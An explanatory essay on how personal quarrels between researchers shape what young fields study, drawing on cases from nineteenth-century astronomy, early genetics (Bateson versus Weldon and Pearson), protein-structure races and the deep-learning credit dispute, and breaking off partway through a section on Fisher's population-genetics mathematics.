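# How personal conflict shapes what a young research field studies, with cases from genetics, climate science and AI

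## How a new field chooses its questions, and where personal conflict comes in

Personal conflict between researchers is one of several things that can shape what a field studies. A research agenda is the set of questions and methods that a field considers worth staffing, funding and publishing. In most fields, it results from many separate choices, as supervisors suggest thesis topics, editors accept papers, funders pick projects and departments hire. A young field has not yet settled its core questions, journals, training routes and funders. A handful of people make most of these choices in a young field, so conflict between them has more effect on what the field studies.

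Personal conflict means hostility or broken trust between particular people. Genetics, climate science and artificial intelligence (AI) all have well-known cases. It is less clear how much these quarrels changed what the fields studied, partly because little is known about how scientists choose questions in general. Xiang, Romero and Teplitskiy (2025), in *Research topic choice*, reviewed work on the subject and found it scattered over several literatures. Santos, in a doctoral thesis on research agendas, wrote that scholars know little about how an agenda forms. *Making sense of conflicts in science*, a Shells and Pebbles essay on nineteenth-century astronomers, notes that few historians have treated quarrels analytically and that nobody has compared how common they are among scientists and among other people. The remaining evidence is case histories, and historians tend to write about the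 spectacular ones.

### Conflict without disagreement, and the reverse

A scientific controversy is a disagreement about a theory, a method or a result. It may turn into a personal conflict, but a personal conflict can also start without any scientific disagreement.

The feud between the British astronomers James South and Richard Sheepshanks had very little to do with science. From about 1830 into the 1850s they fought over the running of the Royal Society, a seat on the council of the Astronomical Society, and a telescope that South had ordered and refused to pay for. Near the end, South accused Sheepshanks of having dodged customs duty on an instrument some thirty years before. By then Sheepshanks had driven South out of the Astronomical Society. According to Shells and Pebbles, the feud led to lost offices, damaged reputations and a lawsuit. The closest thing to a loss for research was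 the telescope, which was meant to be the largest of its kind in the world and was auctioned in lots. But South had judged it defective before the case came to court, so the feud may have had little to do with that loss.

In eleventh-century China, Wang An-shih led the radical reformers in government and the poet Su Shih led a conservative faction against them, yet in retirement the two visited each other to paint and write poetry. The sociologist Randall Collins tells this story in a comparative study, *On the Acrimoniousness of Intellectual Disputes* (2002). He argues that such civility appears where rival networks meet in the same few places and alliances keep shifting. Disputes grow more hostile, in his account, where each faction has its own income and recruits and can do without the other, and more hostile still when the factions also have political allies. If Collins is right, the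 hostility of a dispute depends a good deal on how the factions are funded, and less than one might think on the disputants' characters.

### Why small fields are exposed

New specialties tend to form in a similar way. *The Social and Epistemic Organization of Scientific Work* (Hackett, Parker and colleagues, 2017) describes researchers who start on similar problems without knowing of one another and publish in scattered journals. They notice their common interest, begin to write and meet, and slowly come to agree on problems, definitions and techniques. Midway through this process, the field is little more than a group of acquaintances, and a falling-out can cut a researcher off from data, students or the meeting where the others decide what to do next.

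Referees are the easiest part to put numbers on. Suppose an editor picks two referees at random from everyone competent to judge a paper, and two of those people are the author's enemies. If 200 people are competent, the chance of drawing at least one enemy is about 2 percent. If only ten are, it is about 38 percent. The same holds for funders and jobs: an applicant whom one of thirty funders dislikes has lost little, and an applicant whom one of two dislikes may have to change subject. (Real editors don't pick at random, and a good one will steer around a known feud, if there is anyone left to steer towards.)

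The other weakness is the lack of an agreed standard for what counts as a good problem. The sociologist Richard Whitley gave the standard account in 1984, comparing fields on two dimensions. One is task uncertainty, which is partly technical (whether results are ambiguous and methods depend on personal skill) and partly strategic (which topics matter and which will bring a reputation). The other is mutual dependence, meaning how far researchers need one another's results and how far they must persuade particular colleagues that their problem is important. By this account, a young field looks most exposed to personal conflict when strategic uncertainty is high and reputations depend on a few colleagues, because nobody can point to an accepted standard to show that a hostile judgment is unfair. Gläser, Laudel and colleagues (2018), in *Scientific fields as epistemic regimes*, object that both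 dimensions are very hard to measure, since researchers have no scale on which to report how much they depend on others and uncertainty varies between projects in a single field. Whitley's terms are therefore useful for describing a field but not for ranking fields by risk.

Some harder evidence suggests that personal ties count for more in fields where researchers agree less. Pfeffer (1993), in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*, collected studies comparing fields by their level of consensus. In low-consensus fields, a university's share of US National Science Foundation grants tracked its presence on the advisory board more closely, even after allowing for the size and quality of departments. Having a colleague on a journal's editorial board likewise did more for a university's share of publications. Journals in the physical and biological sciences typically accepted 60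 percent of papers or more, against 20 percent or less in anthropology, sociology, psychology and political science, so editors and referees in the latter fields had many more chances to turn a paper down. These studies measured favour towards one's own institution, not spite, and sociology was hardly a young field at the time. Still, if ties to a board improve a researcher's chances, a bad relationship with its members could plausibly reduce them.

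Collins adds a reason to expect quarrels even among reasonable people. In a history of philosophy across Europe and Asia, Collins found a "law of small numbers", by which a creative period supports between three and six rival schools at once. Attention is limited, so when there are more schools, some fail to recruit pupils and die out. A group that has just won new posts or patrons soon splits, because there are now several places to fill, while groups losing support tend to merge. People who lose their place often had good ideas and know it, so they become bitter. But the evidence comes mostly from philosophers, and Collins deliberately leaves open how far the pattern fits the modern natural sciences, which reach agreement faster. Applying the law to a technical field like AI is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one.

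In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (2005), Scott Frickel and Neil Gross treat a new research programme as something like a political movement, with members working together to push it despite resistance from other scholars. Such a movement is more likely to arise when high-status researchers have complaints about the main direction of their field. It does better when it has access to money and jobs, places such as laboratories and conferences where members can meet recruits, and a message that fits what others in the field already care about. Resistance is part of the definition, so any new agenda will meet some friction, even if nobody bears a grudge. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014) fairly criticises the theory because it lists favourable conditions but includes little on the concrete steps by which they produce a result. We need to know those steps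 to tell whether a particular quarrel mattered.

### AI alignment, AI safety and AI ethics

The modern cases come from three overlapping fields. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Its oldest dedicated organisation, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in 2000, but few academics worked on the subject before about 2014. AI safety includes alignment and also covers accidents, misuse and catastrophic risk from AI. The name spread among machine-learning researchers from about 2016. AI ethics studies the social harms of AI, including problems of fairness, accountability, labour and privacy. It has roots in the computer ethics of earlier decades. Its community formed around workshops on fair and accountable machine learning, which began in 2014 and led to a yearly conference, now called FAccT, in 2018.

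AI safety is still a small field, with roughly 1,100 people working in it full-time in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. The large AI companies employ many of them, and a few donors support much of the rest. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a non-profit safety laboratory, names five main backers for a year's commitments, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The latter put about 86 percent of its 2025 money into AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, which categorises the 89 organisations the fund recommended. There are fewer independent sources of money than donors, because some donors pass money through others, as Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out in its November 2026 list. Safety researchers publish at the big machine-learning conferences, on company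 websites and on online forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

AI ethics gets more of its funding from universities, public research councils and social-justice philanthropy such as the Ford and MacArthur foundations, though technology companies have paid for some of it. Its researchers publish at FAccT and in journals of law, philosophy and social science. The two communities therefore have largely separate funders and send their papers to different reviewers. On Collins's account, that would be a reason to expect hostility between them even if everyone involved were pleasant.

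People in alignment were already thinking about field-building in 2014, when Luke Muehlhauser, then head of MIRI, interviewed Scott Frickel about the theory of movements. In the interview, published on MIRI's site as *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser 2014), Frickel said that winning ideas are those whose champions build networks and alliances to support them, and that it is largely a mistake to think the best new ideas drive science. If he is even half right, who will work with whom affects which questions get onto a field's agenda.

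### Three causal readings and four tests

When a quarrel and a change of agenda turn up together, there are three ways to read them.

Collins describes a quarrel at Harvard that may have changed what biologists studied. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, tried to rebuild the biology department around the study of molecules and declared traditional field biologists outdated. According to Collins, this provoked the field biologists into starting a countermovement, the new subdiscipline of ecology.

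A disagreement over the agenda may instead have come first and caused the quarrel. Johann Baeyer, a Prussian general who measured the shape of the earth, had long held his country's survey work to a stricter standard than the army did. He persuaded an international project to reject the army's measurements. The project's president, Peter Andreas Hansen, then studied them and found nothing wrong. When Hansen's letter saying so became public, Baeyer felt betrayed and a pamphlet war followed. The departure of a group from OpenAI to found Anthropic also raises the question of whether the quarrel or the disagreement over the agenda came first.

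The third possibility is that something else, such as funding or training, produced both. In the 1850s the French government separated the Paris Observatory from the Bureau des Longitudes, which had controlled it. The observatory's new director, Urbain Le Verrier, and the Bureau's astronomers soon became bitter enemies, and they were also competing for the same work on longitudes and the same state money. Le Verrier was by most accounts hard to work for, but two milder directors might have competed too.

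The readings can combine. A small difference may start a quarrel, and the quarrel may widen the difference, since well-funded schools, as Collins observes, answer criticism by moving further apart. So it helps to ask what the quarrel added to a difference that was already there. Four tests bear on this, all of them imperfect:

1. Which came first? One dates the earliest sign of the new agenda (a paper, a grant proposal, a course) and the earliest sign of hostility. The Harvard story does badly here. American ecologists had founded a national society in 1915, four decades before Watson joined the department, so the fight can't have created ecology, although it may have changed how much room Harvard gave it. Order alone doesn't prove cause, since a third factor may lie behind both events.

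2. What did people write privately at the time? Public attacks nearly always speak of truth and standards. After the discovery of Neptune the astronomer John Herschel backed down in public from a suggestion that Le Verrier should share the credit, while complaining in his diary of Le Verrier's "savage letter". Letters and diaries show feeling more honestly than print does. They are weaker on motive, because committed researchers can't easily separate the merit of an idea from the recognition they think it is owed, even in their own minds.

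3. What happened in places without the quarrel? If researchers in another country or laboratory, with similar funding and training, took up the same questions at about the same time, the quarrel explains little. *Governing Science*, a review of how policy affects the content of research, likewise looks to systematic comparison to establish causes. The trouble with young fields is that there may be only one place to look.

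4. What changed when one party died or left? If the neglected question revives soon afterwards, with money and training much as before, that is good evidence that the person was the obstacle. The quarrel in early genetics allows this test, because one of its leaders died in the middle of it. So in principle does the Paris Observatory, where Le Verrier lost the directorship in 1870 to his enemy Charles Delaunay and got it back after Delaunay's sudden death. A difference that outlives both people probably had other supports, though pupils can also inherit a grudge along with a method.

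## Fights over credit, and how they move people between problems

A credit dispute is a fight over who deserves recognition for a result or an idea. Newton and Leibniz fought over the calculus. Robert Gallo and Luc Montagnier fought over the discovery of HIV until the US and French governments negotiated a settlement. Such disputes can change what a field studies because credit is a large part of what scientists work for, and some may switch problems if a dispute makes credit harder to get.

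### The priority rule

Under the priority rule, the first researcher to publish a result gets the credit, and anyone who publishes it later gets little or none. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), the sociologist Robert Merton explained why this leads to fights. A scientist who publishes a result gives it away for anyone to use, so the only property the discoverer keeps is, in Merton's words, "the recognition by others of the scientist's distinctive part" in it.

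Merton thought scientists fight over credit because science as an institution prizes originality so highly that they see a failure to give credit as a breach of the rules, and react much as people do to a theft. He didn't think vanity explained the fights, since modest people got into them too, and friends or countrymen with nothing to gain often fought harder than the discoverers did. Scientists are also expected to be humble, so many are embarrassed to care about credit. Darwin wrote that he hated the idea of writing for priority, but that it would vex him if somebody else published first.

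Two people who fight over priority have usually already chosen the same problem, so it is hard to explain their fight as a by-product of different research agendas, as one can with many other quarrels. Whether anyone chooses different problems after the fight remains to be shown.

Some philosophers argue that the rule spreads researchers sensibly over problems, even if it also causes fights. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines a molecule whose structure every chemist wants to know. There are two ways to find it, X-ray crystallography and guesswork with toy models, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more promising. Chemists who cared only about finding the structure, and not about credit, would all choose crystallography, and if crystallography failed, they would never find it.

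In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize. If a method succeeds, everyone using it has an equal chance of the prize, so each chemist's chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. As more chemists choose crystallography, each one's chance shrinks, until some would do better by switching to modelling. Under the simplest of Kitcher's formulas, the chemists divide roughly in proportion to each method's chance of success given unlimited effort. If that chance is 0.6 for crystallography and 0.3 for modelling, about two-thirds choose crystallography and the rest choose modelling, so this country pursues both methods, unlike the high-minded one.

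Michael Strevens took the argument further in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which tries to explain why the runner-up gets so little credit, however close the race. He argues that a second success usually adds little benefit for society, and that in such cases rewarding only the first is an especially good way to divide people among research programmes.

Both philosophers saw that the rule can fail. In Kitcher's model, a large community can get stuck on one method if the other needs several people before it has much chance, because nobody gains by being the first to switch. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can take a whole group of students along. *Herding and the quest for credit* (Strevens 2013) examines ways the rule might fall short of its promise. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg have criticised both models, according to the University of Pennsylvania's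 *Division of Cognitive Labor*. In their alternative, scientists explore a landscape they don't know beforehand. Their criticism is a serious worry for young fields, because Kitcher's chemists know how many people are using each method and how likely it is to work, and they recognise a correct answer when they see one. Researchers in a young field often can't agree on what a correct answer would look like.

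### Ten researchers and two problems

A quarrel over credit could upset this arrangement, as a small example shows. Ten researchers choose between problem A, worth 10, and problem B, worth 6, and each has a 0.2 chance of solving the problem they choose. If n people work on a problem worth V, the chance that at least one solves it is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, and one solver gets all the credit. Each person's expected credit is therefore V(1 − 0.8ⁿ)/n.

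| Researchers on A and B | Expected credit per head on A | Expected credit per head on B | Expected value of both problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.89 | none | 8.93 |
| 9 and 1 | 0.96 | 1.20 | 9.86 |
| 8 and 2 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 10.48 |
| 7 and 3 | 1.13 | 0.98 | 10.83 |
| 6 and 4 | 1.23 | 0.89 | 10.92 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.34 | 0.81 | 10.76 |

The researchers settle with eight on A and two on B. Nobody moves, because switching from A to B would cut a researcher's expected credit from 1.04 to 0.98, and switching from B to A would cut it from 1.08 to 0.96. But expected value is greatest with six on A and four on B. The two splits differ because researchers compare their shares of the credit, while science gains only what each extra person adds. The eighth person on A gets 1.04 in expected credit but raises the expected value of A by only 0.42. The same person would add 0.77 on B.

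Now suppose the people on problem B fall out. Every result meets a rival claim, referees hesitate and prize committees stay away, so solving B brings only half the credit it used to. Someone working alone on B can now expect 0.6 in credit, against 0.89 for joining the other nine on A, so all ten end up on A. Problem B is still worth 6 to everyone else, but the expected value of the whole effort has dropped about 15 percent, from 10.48 to 8.93. Smaller cuts in credit also move people. Losing about 11 percent of the credit on B drives away one of its two researchers, and losing about 26 percent drives away both.

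This is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. It assumes that:

- the ten are equally able, and their attempts succeed or fail independently;
- they know the values and the odds, and can see where everyone else is working;
- they care about credit and nothing else, and can switch at no cost;
- one solver takes all the credit, and before the quarrel the credit matches the value of the result;
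- nobody enters or leaves the field, and the quarrel spoils credit on B only.

Some real researchers would stay on B because they love the problem or can't easily transfer their skills. But the example also leaves out that a quarrel makes a problem unpleasant to work on.

### What scientists lose when a rival publishes first

Economists have measured how much losing a race to publish hurts researchers in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require researchers to upload a structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it hidden until about the time of publication. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, looked for cases in which separate teams had uploaded the same structure before any of them could see a competitor's. They found 1,611 such races between 1999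 and 2017, involving about 5 percent of all projects.

Scooped teams lost out, but by much less than a strict priority rule would imply. They published about 85 percent of their projects, compared with 88 percent for the winners. They were 20 percent less likely to publish in a top-ten journal and received 21 percent fewer citations over five years, or 44 percent of the combined citations to the two papers. Journal placement accounted for nearly three-quarters of the citation penalty, so editors and referees did more than readers to decide who got the credit.

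Among scientists who had been publishing for seven years or less, those who lost a race were 12 percent less likely than winners to publish anything in the life and medical sciences over the next five years. Experienced scientists who lost kept publishing at almost the same rate as winners but were 5 percent less likely to publish another protein structure, so a few may have turned to other subjects. Winners were slightly more likely to come from highly ranked universities, which could have inflated these differences, although adjusting for the teams' backgrounds barely changed the estimated penalty for the losing papers.

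Hill and Stein also studied teams that learned of a rival's success before they had finished. These teams took 1.4 years longer than teams scooped at the last moment. They tended to put several proteins into one paper, and their titles referred less often to structure and more often to function or mechanism. Losing early therefore pushed them towards a related question that the winner had not answered. This is fairly direct evidence for the kind of movement Kitcher described, though these teams did not move far.

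Reputation also affected the split. A well-known laboratory that beat an obscure one received 65 percent of the citations, while an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46 percent.

Most of these teams didn't know they were racing anybody, so the study measures the credit lost by being scooped, not the effects of hostility. Linking the two requires knowing what researchers expect to lose. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27 percent, when it was about 3 percent. They expected a scooped paper to lose 59 percent of its citations, nearly three times the true figure. "They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Ryan Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025), the magazine of a US business school. In the example, one researcher would stay on problem B if it lost 21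 percent of its credit, but none would if they believed the loss was 59 percent. (The comparison is loose, since only researchers who are scooped lose credit.) A quarrel that frightens researchers could thus drive them all away from a problem even if hardly any of them would lose credit.

Competition also affects the quality of the work. In a companion study, *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) predicted how many citations each protein structure would attract from facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. Structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were 60 percent more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Researchers finished these promising structures more than two months faster, but the structures scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on measures of how precise the data were and how well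 the model fitted them.

To check whether promising proteins were simply harder to solve, Hill and Stein looked at federally funded groups whose job was to cover a wide variety of proteins and who cared less about publishing first. In those groups, quality fell less steeply as promise rose, which suggests that competition caused part of the drop. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers who believed a project was very competitive also worked faster and ran fewer checks. Other teams later recovered most of the lost quality, but improving a structure usually takes a whole new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971. That money and time were not available for new problems.

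### Guillemin and Schally

The race between Roger Guillemin and Andrew Schally was personally hostile, unlike the protein races. Both were looking for the hormones that the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, uses to control the pituitary gland. They worked together in Houston from 1957 until 1962, when Schally left to set up a competing laboratory in New Orleans. The journalist Nicholas Wade tells the story in *The Nobel Duel* (1981). The hormones occur in minute amounts, so Guillemin's group collected tissue from millions of sheep brains and Schally's did the same with pigs. In 1969, within weeks of each other, both groups published the structure of the three-amino-acid hormone that triggers the release of thyroid-stimulating hormone. They then raced to identify other hypothalamic hormones, and in 1977 Guillemin and Schally shared half of a Nobel Prize.

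Two of the best-equipped groups in the field thus spent years on the same few molecules, which friendly groups might have divided between them. The rivalry also seems to have made the field harder to enter. Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar's *Laboratory Life* (1979), a study of Guillemin's laboratory, describes how the field came to accept only a full chemical structure as proof that a hormone existed, which few other groups could afford to produce.

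Guillemin and Schally were already looking for these hormones when they were colleagues, so their quarrel didn't lead them to the problem, though they might have given up sooner without a rival to beat. Rivalry also doesn't explain why the structure of the hormone they had first looked for, which governs the response to stress, remained unknown until 1981, when Wylie Vale, a former member of Guillemin's group, worked it out. That hormone was much harder to solve because it has 41 amino acids.

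### Who invented deep learning?

Some accounts of OpenAI's early years mention grievances over credit, but the longest public credit dispute in AI is over deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. The dispute is between Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. In 1997, Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory (LSTM), a network design that can retain information over long sequences such as sentences or speech.

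The dispute became widely known in 2015, when the three published a review, *Deep learning*, in *Nature*. Schmidhuber replied on his website that they cited one another heavily and left out the people who had come first. He named Alexey Ivakhnenko, who trained networks with many layers in Soviet Ukraine in the 1960s, and Seppo Linnainmaa, who in 1970 published the method now called backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error. Much of the credit he demanded was for other people, as Merton might have expected, although his own laboratory also gained credit from his version of the history.

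The review did cover some of this history. It said that several groups had discovered backpropagation independently in the 1970s and 1980s. It also traced LeCun's image-recognition networks to an earlier design by Kunihiko Fukushima, which it said lacked such a training method. In 2016, LeCun told the *New York Times* that Schmidhuber was "manically obsessed with recognition" and claimed credit he didn't deserve. Schmidhuber replied that LeCun had not given a single example.

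Hinton replied on Reddit in 2020, after Schmidhuber had objected to another of his prizes, and said he would reply only once. He wrote that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors because they didn't know the history. He did claim to have shown clearly that the method could learn interesting internal representations, which made it popular.

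The two sides agree on many of the dates but disagree about whether the discovery is the first publication of an idea or the first demonstration that persuaded others to use it. Structural biologists rarely face this question, because a protein has one structure and the archive records who uploaded it and when. A young field has no such record, and the priority rule can prolong a dispute there for decades without settling it.

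The dispute has continued. When Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, Schmidhuber published a report alleging that the prize rewarded plagiarism. In 2025 he posted a series of notes on who invented particular techniques, including the image-recognition networks associated with LeCun.

It is much harder to find anyone who changed subject because of the dispute. Schmidhuber's rivals did not avoid his methods. Alex Graves, his former doctoral student, went to work with Hinton in Toronto, and in 2013 the two co-wrote, with others, a well-known paper that used LSTM to recognise speech. Bengio's group introduced a simplified relative of LSTM in 2014. Researchers largely abandoned LSTM for language after 2017, but they would have done so even if everybody had been on good terms, because the design that replaced it, the transformer, trains faster on modern chips and gives better results.

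Generative adversarial networks are closer to the worked example because the dispute was about one particular problem. One network produces artificial images, and another tries to tell them from real ones. Ian Goodfellow, Bengio and colleagues introduced these systems in 2014. Schmidhuber holds that they are a special case of an idea he published in 1990, and in 2016 he interrupted a conference tutorial by Goodfellow to argue about the history. The 2014 paper sets out three differences from a related method of his. The dispute does not seem to have spoiled the credit available on this problem, since the topic became one of the most crowded in machine learning for several years. Anyone who improved the images could earn plenty of credit, whoever had thought of the idea first.

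The same holds for world models, networks that learn to predict what will happen next so that a system can plan. Schmidhuber had worked on them since 1990. When LeCun set out his own programme in 2022, Schmidhuber complained that it repeated his earlier work without citing it. LeCun declined to join what he considered a sterile argument over who invented what. Neither gave up the subject, and LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build a company around it.

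The dispute has plainly affected reputations, and probably citations and prizes, although researchers also rediscover and fail to cite each other's work when they haven't quarrelled. There is little evidence that it moved people between problems. By 2015 deep learning was growing so fast, with companies hiring almost anyone who could do it, that a fight among four famous men could do little to put people off a problem. An effect would be easier to look for in the 1990s and 2000s, when few people worked on neural networks and a citation or an invitation mattered more. No one seems to have checked whether students or funders avoided Schmidhuber's topics in those years.

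## Control of journals and referees: the quarrel in early genetics

Gatekeeping means deciding, as an editor, referee, funder or employer, whose work is published or funded, or who is hired. A hostile gatekeeper can stop researchers who want to continue their work, whereas a credit dispute changes what a field studies only if researchers choose to move to other problems. A well-known example of gatekeeping comes from early genetics, when the Cambridge biologist William Bateson fought the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon and Weldon's friend Karl Pearson, a mathematician at University College London. The two sides refereed each other's work, and Weldon and Pearson founded their own journal. *The Origins of Theoretical Population Genetics* (Provine, 1971) makes the classic case that the conflict delayed population genetics, the mathematical study of how inherited variation persists and changes in a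 population.

### Peas and people

Weldon and Pearson were biometricians, who studied heredity by measuring large numbers of individuals and looking for statistical patterns. They built on the work of Francis Galton, who had compared the heights of parents and their adult children. Height varies continuously, and tall parents tend to have tall children, though on average less extreme than themselves. Biometricians expressed this resemblance as a correlation, which is 0 if parent and child are no more alike than strangers and 1 if one height predicts the other perfectly. For height it is about 0.45. Galton's law of ancestral heredity added grandparents and more distant ancestors to the prediction, giving less weight to each earlier generation. Biometricians could do all this without knowing what passes from parent to child.

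Bateson wanted to know the causes. He also thought that new species arose through sudden jumps, while the biometricians believed that natural selection worked on small differences of the kind they measured. In 1900 he read a forgotten 1866 paper by Gregor Mendel, a monk who had crossed varieties of garden pea. Radick, in *Disputed Inheritance* (2023), explains the experiment using flower colour. Mendel crossed purple-flowered plants with white-flowered ones, and all the offspring had purple flowers. When these offspring fertilised themselves, about a quarter of the next generation had white flowers.

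Mendel supposed that each plant has two factors for flower colour and passes on one of them at random. A plant with at least one purple factor has purple flowers, so purple is "dominant" and white "recessive". Two hybrid parents can combine their factors in four equally likely ways, and only one of the four gives a plant with two white factors. The factors never blend, so a white-flowered plant in the third generation is as white as its white grandparent.

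Mendel's explanation worked for peas with purple or white flowers, and Galton's worked for human height. In 1900, it was not obvious that one theory could cover both.

### From friendship to a rival journal

Bateson and Weldon had been close friends at Cambridge, and Radick describes Galton as a mentor to both. Their disagreement became public in 1894, when Bateson published a long catalogue of variations that seemed to come in jumps. Weldon complained in a review that Bateson had never defined "discontinuous" variation. The friendship ended after they argued in *Nature* the following year about the ancestry of the cineraria, a garden flower, and Weldon accused Bateson of quoting his sources carelessly.

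They also competed for control of a committee at the Royal Society, Britain's main scientific academy. In the 1890s Galton led the committee, whose purpose was to promote the measurement of plants and animals, and Weldon and Pearson were members. Bateson and others who preferred breeding experiments joined in 1897. The biometricians had left by 1900, and the committee later published the experiments of Bateson and his colleagues.

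Later in 1900, the Society asked Bateson to referee a long paper by Pearson on the likeness between repeated parts of one organism, such as the leaves of a single tree. Pearson hoped this likeness would explain the likeness between brothers. Bateson objected that Pearson had lumped together different kinds of variation. *Darwinians at War* (Nordmann, 1992) takes this as a sign that the two men saw different facts, because Pearson needed parts that were alike and Bateson was looking for differences in kind. Bateson's criticism circulated among the Society's fellows before Pearson's full paper had appeared. That November, Weldon wrote to Pearson to ask whether starting a journal would be too expensive.

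The first issue of *Biometrika* came out in October 1901, with Weldon, Pearson and the American biologist Charles Davenport as editors. Aldrich, a historian of statistics, points out that the journal was Pearson's organ, not a society's. Pearson used the first volume to answer Bateson, writing that they did "not use the same language".

But the Royal Society published Pearson's paper in 1901, so Bateson had not kept it out. Other cases from these years look similar. The Society's records list Francis Darwin and Weldon as referees for a later set of breeding experiments by Bateson and his colleagues, and that work was published too. In his referee's report, MacMahon (1903) advised against putting a paper by Pearson on Mendel's laws in the *Philosophical Transactions*, the Society's chief journal, but it appeared there in 1904. A critical referee at the Royal Society could annoy an author and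 delay a paper but often could not stop it.

*Biometrika* probably had more effect on the field than any of these reports. Weldon and Pearson could now publish on heredity without a Mendelian referee. In 1902 Weldon used the journal to attack Mendel's account of peas. *Genetic Determinism in the Genetics Curriculum* (Jamieson and Radick, 2017) explains that he published a photograph of pea seeds in every shade between yellow and green, where Mendel had recognised only two colours. Weldon thought a trait's dominance depended on what else was present, and that Mendel had hidden this by first purifying his stocks. He was also the first to notice that Mendel's numbers fit the theory suspiciously well. Bateson replied the same year in an angry book, *Mendel's Principles of Heredity: A Defence*. An editor both men trusted might have made each address the other's best points, but the field had hardly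 anyone who could have done that.

The journal also gave statisticians who worked on living things a place to publish when many biologists disliked mathematics, and it became one of the leading journals in statistics. If Bateson's report helped bring about the journal's founding, the quarrel may have helped statistics more than it helped or harmed genetics.

### The 1904 meeting and Weldon's death

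The sides met in August 1904 at the British Association for the Advancement of Science's meeting in Cambridge, where Bateson was president of the zoology section. Shan reconstructs the two days from the printed reports in *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry*. In his presidential address, Bateson called the statistical approach "a misleading instrument". The next morning two of his collaborators, Edith Saunders and Charles Hurst, reported that garden stocks and rabbits followed Mendel's rules. The results of Weldon's former student Arthur Darbishire were more awkward for him. Darbishire had been crossing Japanese waltzing mice with albinos, in experiments that the biometricians expected to count against Mendel, but he admitted that some of the results seemed to support Mendel.

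Weldon answered that, until there were better experiments, it was safer to describe heredity statistically than to assume a mechanism that nobody could demonstrate. Pearson proposed a three-year truce because he thought only further research could settle the matter. By Pearson's account, Bateson refused and held up the volumes of *Biometrika* as proof of the biometricians' folly. The chairman said the debate had been valuable. Reginald Punnett, another of Bateson's collaborators, remembered the day as a complete victory for Bateson's side. Pearson and Punnett were both partisans, and Punnett's account dates from 1950.

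Darbishire later argued that the two theories were compatible, because Mendel's described what happens in an individual and the biometricians' in a population. He also wrote a fable about the meeting, in which a young man tells two quarrelling chiefs that both may be right and pleases neither. The fable is one man's account, but he was at the meeting, and it suggests that taking a middle position did a junior researcher some harm.

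In the winter of 1905–6, Weldon searched racehorse stud books for exceptions to a Mendelian rule that Hurst had proposed for coat colour. He died of pneumonia in April 1906, aged 46. Bateson wrote to his wife that he owed Weldon the chief awakening of his life, and that Weldon had set out to destroy his work. The public fight eased after Weldon's death. Cambridge gave Bateson a chair in 1908, and in 1910 he and Punnett founded the *Journal of Genetics*, so the Mendelians now had a journal as well.

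### Yule's answer

George Udny Yule, a statistician and former assistant to Pearson, had argued in November 1902 that Mendel's laws and the law of ancestral heredity were "perfectly consistent the one with the other" and might belong to a single theory. He thought Mendel had found a process that could produce the statistical pattern, and that the statistical law would still hold where Mendel's simple rules failed. Yule blamed much of the quarrel on Bateson's misreading of Galton and Pearson. A month earlier, Hugh Richardson had suggested in *Nature* that the two theories might both be true.

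Pearson tested whether Mendelian factors could explain traits like height, and in 1904 he concluded that they could not. Hill (2018) explains his reasoning in *Contributions to quantitative genetic models by Yule and by Weinberg*. Pearson assumed that dominance was always complete, so that one copy of the dominant factor had the same effect as two. For a single gene whose two forms are equally common, in a population that mates at random, a child has a 5/6 chance of showing the dominant trait if a given parent shows it, and a 1/2 chance if that parent does not. The difference, 1/3, is the correlation between parent and child, and adding more genes of the same sort leaves it unchanged. The correlations Pearson measured were higher, between 0.45 and 0.5, so he rejected Mendelism as an explanation of continuous traits.

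Yule found the mistake in 1906. If a person with one copy falls halfway between a person with none and a person with two, each extra copy in a parent adds half a copy to the child on average, and the correlation rises to 1/2. Differences in upbringing and nutrition then lower it, to 0.45 if they account for a tenth of the variation. So Pearson's data fitted Mendel's theory if dominance was incomplete.

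Few people took this up. The feud is one possible explanation, since Yule had told both sides they were wrong and neither had much reason to publicize it. His relations with Pearson were also getting worse. In a referee's report on two other papers by Yule in December 1905, Pearson complained of misrepresentation and asked for a chance to reply, although he had read only the abstracts (Pearson, 1905). There are also more ordinary explanations. Yule's 1906 note was little more than two pages long, appeared in conference proceedings and dealt with a limited case, and he then moved on to other statistical work.

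### Fisher's paper and its two referees

Ronald Fisher worked out the full mathematics. His central idea was that many discrete factors, each with a small effect, add up to a trait that looks continuous. Fisher later had a long dispute of his own with the American geneticist Sewall Wright.

Suppose each gene affecting height has two equally common forms, one of which adds a centimetre per copy. Everyone has two copies of each gene, the genes are independent, and people mate at random.

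| Genes affecting height | Possible heights | Share of people at the middle height | Share at the greatest height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 31% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 21 | 18% | about one in a million |

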